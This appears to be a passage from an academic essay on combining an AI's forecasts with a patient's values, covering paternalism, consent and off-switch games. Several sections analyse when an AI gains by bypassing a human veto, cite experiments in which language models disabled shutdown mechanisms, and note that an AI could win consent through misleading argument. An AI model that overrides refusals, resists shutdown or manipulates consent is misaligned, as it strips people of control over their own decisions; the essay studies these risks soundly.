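Neither AI knows about type C, so both always report that surgery has a 0.9 chance of success. If their errors are independent and both report type A, the chance of type C is about 0.12, and surgery has a 0.79 chance of working. If instead one reports A and the other B, the chance of type C rises to 0.57, and surgery has only a 0.39 chance of working. The patient should then refuse surgery, even though both AIs recommend it and report a 0.9 chance of success.

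No weighting of the two forecasts could have produced 0.39, because both are 0.9. The patient would have had surgery even under the worst-case rule over weights. Yang's rules all assume that the decision maker respects unanimous expert advice, which he considers more plausible when the decision maker is confident in the panel as a whole. A better design would use the AIs' reasons as evidence and estimate how often both AIs are wrong when their reasons conflict. The patient's pessimism is a belief about the facts, so the hospital shouldn't record it as caution.

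### Leaving some options unranked

In the model of sets of beliefs that Danan and colleagues used, a patient who hears a range of 0.65 to 0.95 has no preference yet between accepting and refusing, because the range includes her threshold of 0.7.

The difference from the worst-case rule matters for the patient's consent. Operating on a patient who follows that rule overrides her refusal, but an undecided patient has expressed no preference to override. The hospital can't tell the two apart from a single answer of "accept" or "refuse". If it asks again, an undecided patient may change her answer, as Benavoli and colleagues warned, but a patient who follows the worst-case rule would refuse every time.

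An undecided patient also differs from one who finds the two options equal. If the surgeon could improve every outcome of surgery, raising its value by 0.01 throughout the range, the patient who had found the options equal would now choose surgery, but the undecided patient would still be undecided because surgery could be worth anything from 0.66 to 0.96.

Allowing incomplete preferences has the advantage that the principal doesn't have to invent an attitude to ambiguity. Better evidence may make one unnecessary. If the AI can narrow the range to between 0.72 and 0.9, surgery is better at every probability in that range, and the patient can accept it without deciding how much weight to give the worst case.

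### Respecting everyone when some probabilities are more plausible

A set of probabilities treats every member alike, but a patient may consider 0.65 most plausible, 0.75 less so and 0.9 barely credible. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, asks whether allowing such gradations would make it easier to respect several people at once. In his model, a person ranks act f at least as high as act g only if

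Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(g(s)), for every probability distribution p.

The number c(p) is the largest shortfall she will overlook if f is worse than g under p. It is 0 for the distributions she considers most plausible and larger for less plausible ones.

Nakamura assumes that everyone has preferences of this kind, and that the collective does too. Utilities have no upper or lower limit, and for each person there is a pair of outcomes whose difference matters only to her. The collective must rank f at least as high as g whenever everyone does. He proves that its utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, and that

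c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p), for every person i and every p,

where c₀ belongs to the collective and aᵢ is person i's weight. The collective must consider some distribution most plausible, so c₀ is 0 there. Everyone with a positive weight must then have a c of 0 there too. Unless everyone shares a most plausible distribution, the collective has to ignore someone completely.

The proof relies on choices that matter to only one person. If two acts differ only in ways that the patient cares about, everyone else is indifferent, so the collective has to follow her ranking. It can't do this reliably if it takes seriously a probability that she would overlook. Nakamura shows that the same constraints follow from a weaker principle, under which the collective must follow each person's ranking in such private matters but otherwise must follow unanimous preferences only about certain outcomes.

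Nakamura's result is more restrictive than that of Danan and colleagues, who required only that people's sets of plausible probabilities overlap. If the patient considered anything from 0.6 to 0.75 plausible and the firm anything from 0.7 to 0.9, the collective could give weight to both by using 0.72. In Nakamura's model, the collective can't do this if the patient finds 0.65 most plausible and the firm 0.8, even though both consider 0.72 reasonable. It also couldn't if their most plausible figures were 0.65 and 0.66. An AI with no utilities doesn't count as a person in the theorem, but the collective still can't use its best estimate unless everyone with a positive weight considers that estimate most plausible.

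The theorem doesn't cover a bounded scale that runs only from death at 0 to recovery at 1, unless further outcomes are added. The model also allows inconsistent rankings. Someone may rank f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, without ranking f at least as high as h, because two shortfalls that she would overlook separately can add up to one that she wouldn't. Nakamura defends accepting such rankings in order to represent gradual plausibility, but a designer may not want them from a system that makes thousands of decisions. Requiring the collective's rankings to be consistent doesn't remove the impossibility, though, because its whole set of probabilities must then lie among those that everyone with a positive weight considers most plausible.

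Danan and colleagues avoided their impossibility result by respecting unanimity only when people have the same tastes. Nakamura explains that this doesn't carry over neatly to his model, because c is measured in units of utility. If an analyst multiplies a patient's utilities by ten, the patient's c must also be multiplied by ten to keep her preferences the same. An AI could therefore tell her which probabilities it considers most plausible, but it couldn't supply the rest of c without knowing her utility scale. It is still an open question whether some other reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would work.

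## Deciding whether the principal's own preference should bind the agent

An AI can have the patient's utilities and her attitudes to risk and ambiguity right and still recommend an operation that she refuses. In the original version of her choice, she would consent if she put the chance of success at 0.7 or higher. Even after she and the AI have shared all their information, she puts it at 0.6 and the AI puts it at 0.9. Expected utility theory doesn't answer the moral question of whether her refusal should bind the hospital if she is a competent adult.

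Few hospitals would operate on a competent adult who refuses. But an AI that manages a person's savings could make a trade she would have rejected, before she had a chance to object. Designers therefore have to decide whether the person's preference should bind the AI, even where doctors consider that question settled.

### Correcting a mistaken preference

Harsanyi, whose theorem requires shared probabilities, later distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He thought only the true ones should count. On this view, the patient's refusal has no authority of its own if it rests on a bad forecast. She wants to recover but has misjudged how, like Ben when he picks up anchovies although he wants tuna.

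Ben can open the can and see his mistake, but nobody can show the patient hers. If she knew all the facts, she would know whether the operation would succeed, and she would want it only if it would. The AI doesn't have that information either, so it can only estimate a 0.9 chance that her fully informed self would consent, while she estimates 0.6. "Correcting" her preference therefore means replacing her forecast with the AI's, which is reasonable only if the AI's is better.

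The hospital couldn't justify overruling patients by asking them later whether they approved, because those who died couldn't answer. Suppose it operated on 100 people who had refused. The survivors might all say they were glad whether 90 recovered or only 60, even though with 60 recoveries the operations would have done more harm than good by the patients' own utilities.

John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows where the argument from corrected preferences is convincing. Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto the bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought a competent adult should be warned and then left free to cross. The patient has already been warned, so while Harsanyi's view gives a good reason to tell her what the AI knows, it gives a weaker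 one to operate once she knows it and disagrees.

### Acting on her own beliefs

According to Villiger, a person's own beliefs and utilities determine her preferences, and her preferences determine which choice is rational for her. He requires the beliefs to be justified but allows some ignorance and error, since otherwise ordinary people could hardly ever choose rationally. A patient with good grounds for a probability of 0.6 can therefore rationally refuse even if 0.9 is the better estimate.

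A patient's refusal of surgery can be rational given her beliefs without obliging the hospital to respect it. Someone who drinks bleach from a bottle labelled "water" is choosing rationally, but anyone nearby should still stop her. The case for respecting the patient's refusal also needs the claim that surgery requires her actual consent, and that the consent she would have given with different beliefs is no substitute. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that an adult is unable to decide. She must be able to understand and weigh the relevant information, but someone can do that and still disagree with an AI.

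Responsibility also depends on who chooses. Operating on many patients like her might raise their total utility, but some would die from operations they had refused, and the hospital would be responsible for those deaths in a way it wouldn't be if the patients had consented.

The main drawback of this view is that it protects large mistakes as well as small ones. If the AI put the chance at 0.999 and had an almost perfect record, her refusal would be just as binding. A defender can say that the hospital should check her understanding more carefully when she has more to lose, but if she does understand, the defender has to accept the loss.

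### Choosing for oneself or for someone else

In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) says that whether the principal's own preference should bind the agent depends on whose interests are at stake. In his example, two people can invest in a project that returns ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They should invest if the chance that both events happen is above 0.1.

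| | First event | Second event | Both events | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Decline |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Decline |
| Average for each event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Invest |

Both want to decline the investment, but if they average their probabilities for each event and then multiply the averages, they will invest. Nehring assumes that each knows what the other believes and that they have nothing left to discuss, as with the patient and the AI.

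Nehring thinks the case for declining is strong if they are investing their own money and will share the profits. Anyone who insists that 0.25 is the right probability is telling both of them that they should believe something they don't. He offers two defences against this kind of paternalism. The "pluralist" defence is that disagreement doesn't show anyone is irrational, because people may reasonably start from different priors. The "liberal" defence is that even if they are irrational, they have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

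Now suppose they are trustees investing for a child. They have no legitimate stake in the result, so their shared wish to decline is not in itself a reason to decline. They also have no right to make mistakes with the child's money. Nehring argues that they may then invest, because their opinions about the separate events already contain all the relevant information and their agreement on 0.09 adds none.

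By this standard, the patient's refusal binds the hospital because the operation is her own affair. The pluralist defence is less convincing against an AI with a long record of accurate forecasts than against a fellow investor, but the liberal defence doesn't depend on who forecasts better. If the patient were four years old and her mother refused on her behalf, with the same three figures, the mother's position would be much closer to a trustee's. The mother's wish to refuse would count only as evidence about what was best for the child, and the AI's forecast might well be better evidence. The combined decision is therefore easier to defend when it overrides guardians, trustees and officials than when it overrides people choosing for themselves.

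Nehring's distinction still doesn't determine which probabilities to use. He accepts that a sole trustee with either person's opinions should decline to invest, since 0.09 would be the trustee's own best estimate, although the two trustees together may invest. He suggests that a group that takes responsibility for a decision has a judgement that doesn't belong to any of its members, but admits that this is paradoxical. He also leaves open what to do when people have both an interest and a responsibility. The households that oppose the flood wall are in that position, because a flood would also ruin the homes of children who had no say.

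Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, gives another reason to respect those households. The usual argument for intervention is that people's beliefs conflict, he argues, so there is less reason to intervene when everyone affected agrees on a probability. But his argument applies to a society that has no better information than its members, and an AI that has noticed all three signs of flooding has better information than the households.

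### Consent in advance

The patient may also have preferences about who decides. If she agreed beforehand to let the AI overrule her, operating over her objection would carry out one of her own choices.

Whether she has a reason to agree depends on her alternatives. In the version of her case where she expected the AI to report 0.99 in 50 cases out of 100, with every operation succeeding, but would have refused if it reported exactly 0.9, letting the AI decide was worth 0.845 to her. Hearing its report before deciding for herself was worth 0.85. If she can hear the report first, she gains nothing by giving up the decision, as long as she trusts herself to use the report well.

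She might not trust herself. Suppose she thinks she may panic and refuse even if the AI reports 0.99. Each such refusal would cost her 0.3, so if she would panic in a fraction *k* of those 50 cases, deciding for herself is worth

0.85 − 0.15k.

Letting the AI decide is better if *k* is above one-thirtieth. Even a small risk of panic can therefore justify advance consent.

An agreement that lets the hospital overrule her only when the AI reports at least 0.95 would be better still. It is worth 0.85 however likely she is to panic at 0.99, because she still makes the decision when the report is 0.9. It also avoids a moral problem. If she had agreed to let the AI decide everything and then calmly refused at 0.9 because of beliefs she already held when she signed, operating would hold her to a bargain she made for the sake of other cases, whereas operating after she panicked at 0.99 would do what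 she signed the agreement for.

But the hospital may not be able to tell panic from a good reason. Her values might also have changed since she signed, so that the agreement no longer represents what she wants. Advance consent is strongest when it is recent, specifies the kind of objection it covers, and comes from someone who knew how the AI had performed on similar cases.

Some people would rather make their own decisions even if they decide less well. An analyst could treat being overruled as a loss, *d*, and have the hospital operate only if 0.9 − *d* is greater than 0.7. But the hospital could then override the patient's wish to decide whenever the forecast was good enough, and someone who claims a right to refuse surgery usually means that a good forecast is not enough to override it.

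### Happyville

In 1992 the economist Paul Portney described Happyville, a town whose citizens fear their drinking water although experts consider it safe. Their mistake makes them want a protective measure, while the patient's makes her refuse one.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, imagine a benevolent Director of Environment Protection who must decide whether to pay for cleaning water that is safe but that citizens believe is unsafe. A "populist" Director maximises welfare using the citizens' beliefs, and may therefore pay. Salanié and Treich show that a "paternalistic" Director, who uses his own belief that the water is safe, would sometimes pay too, because he has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation.

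Suppose, for example, that cleaning the water costs £200 a year for each household. Every household believes that drinking the water now does it £300 of harm a year, but would trust the water after the cleanup. In fact, the water is already harmless.

| What households do now | Benefit by their beliefs | Benefit by the Director's beliefs | Who would pay £200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink it, having no alternative | £300 | £0 | Only the populist |
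| Buy bottled water for £250 | £250 | £250 | Both |
| Buy bottled water for £150 | £150 | £150 | Neither |

When bottled water costs £250, the paternalistic Director pays for the cleanup because the cleanup stops households from spending money on bottles they don't need. The two Directors agree whenever people buy bottled water, since the bottles cost the same whoever is right about the tap water's danger. A designer who relies on an expert's probabilities therefore needs the expert to forecast how people will behave as well as how dangerous the water is.

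The same applies to the hospital. By the AI's figures, operating on the patient despite her refusal gains 0.2. If just one other person heard about it and avoided a treatment worth 0.2 to them, the gain would disappear.

Whether people are too fearful or too careless may matter less than one would expect. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations a difference in beliefs changes the best regulation by an amount that depends only on the size of the difference, not on which side overestimates the risk.

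The Director should act differently under the other views. If the citizens' consent is what matters, he should clean the water when they vote for it and pay for it themselves, even in the first row of the table. Nehring's distinction gives the same result, because the water and the money are their own. If a neighbouring town had to pay half the cost, the Director would need a better reason than the citizens' belief. If the citizens had earlier agreed to let a panel of experts rule on water safety, a Director who respected advance consent would follow the panel until the citizens changed that agreement.

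### Whether fear counts as a harm

Living in fear of the water is unpleasant even if the water is harmless. Partly for this reason, *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) models people's wellbeing as depending on both objective and perceived risks. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and also counts the mental suffering that a perceived risk causes. A regulator who trusts only the experts' probabilities should therefore still care about public fear.

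For the households that have no alternative to tap water, worrying about it might be as bad as losing £240 a year each. If the £200 cleanup would end the worry, even the paternalistic Director should pay for it, for a gain of £40. But if he could halve the worry by spending £10 per household on publishing regular test results, he would gain £110, so he should do that first. The remaining worry would be as bad as losing £120, so the cleanup would no longer be worth its cost.

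In the patient's case, being wheeled into surgery while believing that she has a 40 per cent chance of dying would be terrifying, whatever the true chance. If F(q) is the cost of that fear when her own probability of success is q, operating is worth

p · u(recovery) + (1 − p) · u(death) − F(q) = 0.9 − F(0.6).

The combined decision is to operate only if her fear lowers the utility of the operation by less than 0.2, assuming she isn't also afraid of staying untreated. Her own forecast re-enters the calculation only because it affects how she feels. The chance of death is still the AI's 0.1, and using her 0.4 there too would undo the division between beliefs and values.

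Any fear she would actually feel belongs in the utilities, just as pain does. But fear is hard to measure, and people who want something from a regulator have a reason to exaggerate it. Counting it also doesn't explain why overruling her is wrong. If a nurse secretly sedated her before she knew about the operation, she would feel no fear, but the hospital would still have operated without her consent.

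### When people overrule others

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants called Choice Architects decided which options other participants, called Choosers, would have. The options were sets of payments on different dates. Choice Architects often removed the options that paid less but sooner, believing that this would help the Choosers, even though they could have given advice instead.

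The Choice Architects restricted impatient choices even when all the payments were in the future, so the common argument that money available today tempts people away from what they really want doesn't apply. They behaved as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own aspirations, and they weren't removing options that they wished they could resist themselves. Their behavior in the laboratory predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

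People who say they are only correcting someone's mistakes may also be replacing that person's values. A decision that combines the expert's probabilities with the patient's utilities avoids this if it actually uses those utilities. A language model that makes the final choice itself might not avoid it, since several models chose more cautiously for a person than for themselves.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, studied a situation closer to the patient's. They ran two experiments with members of the American public, 14,000 in all according to *Paternalistic preferences in the United States*. Each "spectator" could intervene when another person, the "stakeholder", misunderstood the available options and was about to choose against their own preferences. A soft intervention gave the stakeholder information and left the choice open, while a hard one removed the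 freedom to choose.

A large majority of spectators made the soft intervention, but only a minority made the hard one. It didn't matter whether the stakeholder was responsible for the mistake. Bartling and colleagues estimate that about half the spectators were "welfarists" and about a third were "libertarian paternalists", who want to guide others' choices without restricting them. People in a survey experiment covering 58 countries shared the Americans' preference for soft paternalism overall, though its strength varied widely.

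These results support giving the patient the AI's forecast before considering a stronger intervention. They are less informative about what to do now, because she has seen the forecast and still disagrees. Her mistake is also less certain than the stakeholder's, since the AI could be wrong. If most people won't take away someone's choice to prevent a known mistake, they would probably be even more reluctant to do so over a disputed forecast.

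Respecting a choice can also be self-serving. In the theory of *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), people's mistakes generally make letting them choose freely less attractive, but an intervener with his own interests can benefit when those mistakes lead people towards the option he prefers. The patient's insurer, which doesn't want to pay for surgery, could praise her right to refuse it and not want to correct her forecast. An auditor should therefore check when a system defers to people as well as when it overrules them.

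In all of these experiments, people overruled other people. Surveys about AI mostly ask whether people would accept its decisions at all. For example, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked respondents in two waves how acceptable it would be for an AI to make various decisions and how much control humans should keep, and found that acceptance had fallen. Someone who would let an AI make a decision might still object if it reversed one she had already made, so the survey is only indirect evidence about overruling.

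### When people dispute the expert's superiority

The argument from corrected preferences depends on the AI being the better forecaster, and the AI's overall record may not show that it is. Suppose the AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.9 chance of a successful operation, and 900 of the operations would in fact succeed. After talking to the AI, 900 patients consent and 100 refuse.

| | Patients | Operations that would succeed | Success rate |
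|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 900 | 837 | 93% |
| Refuse | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but the patients who refuse are right to do so if they need a 0.7 chance. Some of them may have noticed symptoms that they can't describe well enough for the AI to use. The hospital has no results for operations that patients refused, so it has the least evidence about the patients it would overrule. The AI could treat refusal as evidence and lower its forecast, but it would have to estimate by how much.

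The AI's confidence can't settle the dispute either. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They include cases where training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that a harmful action is good. If the developer meant the AI to respect refusals, and the AI arranged a harmful operation because it was sure the patient was mistaken, that could be misalignment in this sense.

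Public authorities face a similar difficulty. Salanié and Treich (2005) suggest in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that authorities may fail to build a consensus about risks because people don't find them credible. If people distrust an expert, repeating the forecast won't make it authoritative to them.

A dispute about the AI's record weakens some positions much more than others. Someone who wants to correct the patient's preference must first show that the AI is more accurate for patients who refuse. A guardian who opposes the AI's forecast can reasonably ask for an independent one. Advance consent based on a good record loses much of its force if the record turns out to be misleading. The right to refuse doesn't depend on the record.

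### When the decision is irreversible

Surgery can't be undone, but a patient whose illness is slow can refuse it today and accept it next month. Suppose a test next month will show for certain whether the operation would succeed. If she waits, she can have the operation if it would work and live untreated if it wouldn't.

| | By her forecast | By the AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 0.60 | 0.90 |
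| Never operate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait for the test, before any cost of waiting | 0.88 | 0.97 |

By the AI's forecast, waiting is better than operating now if the loss from the delay is less than 0.07. By her own forecast, waiting is better than never operating if that loss is less than 0.18. If the loss is below 0.07, she and the AI should both want to wait, although they still disagree about the operation.

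A preference for reversible options doesn't always favour refusal. If the patient's illness would kill her tonight, refusing would be as final as surgery, and there would be no time for a test. Her utility for living untreated would also have to change, because she would have little life left to value. If she still refused after the hospital had explained this, the hospital would have the strongest reason to operate on Harsanyi's view, but it still could not do so without violating her right to refuse.

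If she arrived unconscious and had never expressed a view about such an operation, the hospital would have no refusal to overrule. It could combine the AI's probabilities with whatever her family knew about her values, and the main danger would be getting those values wrong.

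## Acting when the principal still objects

When a patient refuses an operation that is recommended based on the AI's probabilities and her utilities, the hospital should first find out what she disagrees with. It may have recorded her utilities incorrectly, and correcting them may end the conflict. If her utilities are right and she doubts the AI's forecast, the hospital has to choose how its AI responds.

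### Finding the source of the disagreement

A patient can reject the stated probability, the description of the outcomes, the utilities, or the way the calculation weighs risk. Each of the four women below has heard the AI's forecast of 0.9 and refuses.

| What she rejects | Her position | Operating, to her | Living untreated, to her | Combined decision, once corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | She puts the chance of success at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Operate |
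| Outcomes | "Success" includes a 0.4 chance of surviving with limited walking, which she values at 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Do not operate |
| Utilities | The hospital recorded 0.7 for living untreated, but she values it at 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Do not operate |
| Risk weighting | She accepts every figure but raises probabilities to the fourth power | 0.66 | 0.70 | Do not operate |

Only the woman who doubts the probability still faces a combined decision that she rejects. The others were right to object, because the hospital had left out something about what they want.

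The quickest way to find out whether she disputes the probability is to ask whether she would have the operation if she were certain that the chance of success was 0.9. If she says yes, she disputes the probability. If she says no, the hospital can show her the possible results twelve months after surgery and ask whether she would count them all as successes. It can then check her utilities, and finally her attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities. She may object on several grounds, so the hospital should recalculate after each correction.

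A time trade-off can separate unusual utilities from unusual caution, while a standard gamble mixes them together. The woman who values living untreated at 0.95 would give up only six months of a ten-year life to have full health for the rest, while the cautious woman would give up three years. The hospital needs to distinguish the two only if it will use the women's answers for other treatments.

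It should also record her utilities before she hears the forecast. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person has no incentive to misreport her preferences to a robot that learns how she ranks whole acts. She can have such an incentive when her utilities are combined with an expert's probabilities. A patient who doubts the 0.9 could stop the operation by claiming that living untreated is worth 0.95 to her. If she raises her figure after hearing the forecast, she may have reconsidered how much she values living untreated, or she may be using the only number the hospital lets her control to support her refusal.

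### Four ways to respond

The table compares four responses to a dispute that really is about the probability. It applies each one to the operation and to a much smaller decision, a share trade that could lose an investor £50.

| Response | The operation | The trade |
|---|---|---|
| Report the evidence and ask again | Goes ahead only if her estimate reaches 0.7 | The investor has to study every trade |
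| Leave her a veto | Does not go ahead | Goes ahead unless she stops it |
| Require approval above a stated loss | Does not go ahead | Goes ahead if her limit is above £50 |
| Act and explain | Goes ahead against her will | Goes ahead, and she can sell the shares later |

Reporting the evidence is the natural first step because it may end the dispute and leaves every other response available. If the patient still refuses, the only response that would override her is to act and then explain, and an explanation after surgery comes too late to help her. An investor who gets an explanation after a trade can still reverse the decision or change her instructions.

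Requiring approval above a stated loss is a sensible compromise for an agent that makes many decisions, but the designer has to say whose probabilities to use when measuring the loss. The combined decision never has a lower expected utility than the principal's preferred option under the AI's probabilities, so a limit on expected loss measured that way would never require her approval. The most she could lose is a better measure, because she and the AI can agree on it even when they disagree about the odds. The limit should also apply to the total loss from linked decisions, since forty trades that could each lose £50 could lose £2,000 if they all depend on the same event.

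### What a veto tells the agent

A designer might hope that an AI with the right goals will accept a veto even if no rule forces it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument for this. It uses an assistance game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0, but only the human knows U.

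A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, the robot gains

Δ = min{E(U | U > 0) · P(U > 0), E(−U | U < 0) · P(U < 0)}

by waiting. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

Suppose the AI is 80 per cent confident that the patient values living untreated at 0.7 and 20 per cent confident that she values it at 0.95. If she accepts its forecast of 0.9, operating would gain her 0.2 in the first case and lose her 0.05 in the second. On average, operating without asking would gain her 0.15 and asking first would gain her 0.16, because she would refuse exactly when the operation is bad for her. If she refused, the AI could infer that her value is 0.95.

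The argument depends on her choice following her interests. If the robot's power failed at random, as in a lightning strike, the failure would tell it nothing about U, and it would have no reason to welcome one. For a human who sometimes makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and derive

Δ = σ² · E(π′) − |μ| · P(C).

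Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain about her values, and less when it is confident or she makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

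Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017). *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result from Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction.

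The argument fails for the patient who doubts the forecast, because she would refuse whether living untreated was worth 0.7 or 0.95 to her. If the AI thinks she believes its forecast with probability *s*, waiting for her answer is worth 0.16*s* and operating without asking is still worth 0.15, so it should wait only if *s* is above about 0.94. She has said the chance is 0.6, so *s* is 0, and an AI that uses its own probabilities expects to gain nothing by waiting.

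Her veto could still be evidence about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows a person's utilities perfectly may lack a fact she has, and so do something she knows to be disastrous. But once she has shared everything she can describe, the AI may conclude that her refusal adds little to its forecast.

### When the human and the AI know different things

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't. In their main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

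| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The AI is then right to bypass her some of the time, even though she is rational and they have the same utilities.

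Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's observations add nothing to what the other side already knows, the better-informed side can make every decision. An AI can therefore always defer to a human if she already knows everything it has observed, or if it can tell her first. In the example, if the AI told her which code it has, she would choose correctly every time and the average would rise to 2.

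Giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks her first when she knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send more messages can also make it defer less if it still can't tell her everything.

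These results assume a single decision, a rational human, no penalty for asking questions, and a shared prior. The shared prior matters most in the patient's case. If the human and the AI share a prior, a human who has heard all the AI's evidence will reach the AI's conclusion, so the AI loses nothing by deferring to her. But the patient has heard the evidence and still says 0.6. Garber and colleagues leave differing priors to future work.

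Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds a model that closely resembles the combined decision, in which the human knows how she values the outcomes and the AI knows how likely they are. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The operator would gain 430 if the shelf is sound and lose 840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is damaged, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead.

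The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. Asking costs 100, and if the principal treats the question as routine, she will say yes anyway, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she takes the question as a warning and stops the retrieval. The robot should then ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent.

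This gives a designer a way to set the threshold at which the agent must seek approval, and a reason not to set it too low. If the agent asks about everything, the principal can't tell from its questions which decisions deserve her attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats human oversight as limited, and studies when to use it. Neither approach makes an AI obey a patient who has understood the warning and disagrees with it.

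For the principal's veto to hold whatever the agent predicts, it has to be a rule that the agent doesn't weigh against its forecast. In their work on whole acts, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, which means the agent first discards every option that disobeys the instruction and only then compares expected utilities. Under such a rule, even a forecast of 0.999 couldn't outweigh a refusal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, with utilities that reward the agent for keeping its off switch working.

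Stating the rule in a prompt may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put the most important instructions. A hospital should therefore enforce the patient's veto outside the model, for example with separate software that blocks surgery bookings without her consent.

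### When advice makes the decision worse

Telling the patient what the AI knows respects her authority, but she may combine it badly with what she already knows. Suppose her operation had an even chance of success until a scan doubled the odds. The chance is now two-thirds, just below her threshold of 0.7, so she should refuse. The AI's only evidence is the same scan, and it also reports two-thirds. If she takes its report as fresh evidence, she doubles the odds again, arrives at 0.8 and consents, although either of them deciding alone would have correctly refused.

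Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They measure the benefit of advice as the value of the AI's additional information minus the loss from the person's misuse of it. This benefit depends on how much of the AI's information she already has.

| Overlap in information | A weak AI | A stronger AI | A very strong AI |
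|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps the person | Helps the person | Does better alone |
| Intermediate | Makes the person worse | Helps the person | Does better alone |
| High | Makes the person worse | Does better alone | Does better alone |

The last column assumes that people never learn to use the advice better. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss, so it supports letting the AI make the forecast but not letting it choose what to value.

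In experiments, AI advice has sometimes improved people's performance and sometimes worsened it. Amin and colleagues cite work in which it improved medical imaging and customer service, and a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A pair can fall short of that standard and still do better than the person would have alone. All these studies predate current AI systems, which forecast better but don't necessarily make people better at using forecasts.

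According to Amin and colleagues, explaining an AI's answers has not reduced people's overreliance on AI, and in some experiments may have increased it. A list of the evidence behind the forecast would be more useful to the patient than an explanation. If the list showed that the AI had relied on the scan she already knew about, she would have less reason to count the scan twice.

Guo and Spiess propose that an algorithm point out a few important facts in a case instead of giving a recommendation. The person can check those facts and combine them with her own knowledge and preferences. Their central concern is whether she considers why the algorithm chose those facts, as a "sophisticated" reader would, or treats them as if they had been picked at random, as a "naive" reader would. They recommend designing for naive readers, because a system designed for sophisticated ones can mislead naive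 ones badly.

They tested this in a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error of a naive reader's estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts about every home. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts. No people took part, so the simulation shows what selection could achieve if readers behaved as assumed. An algorithm that can improve a reader's judgement by leaving out true facts could also distort it that way.

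### Obtaining consent by changing her mind

An AI that needs the patient's agreement can get it by raising her estimate from 0.6 to 0.7. If it does this by sharing good evidence, it is doing what the hospital wants. But an AI that pursues the combined decision gains just as much by convincing her with a misleading argument, and the signed consent form won't show which method it used.

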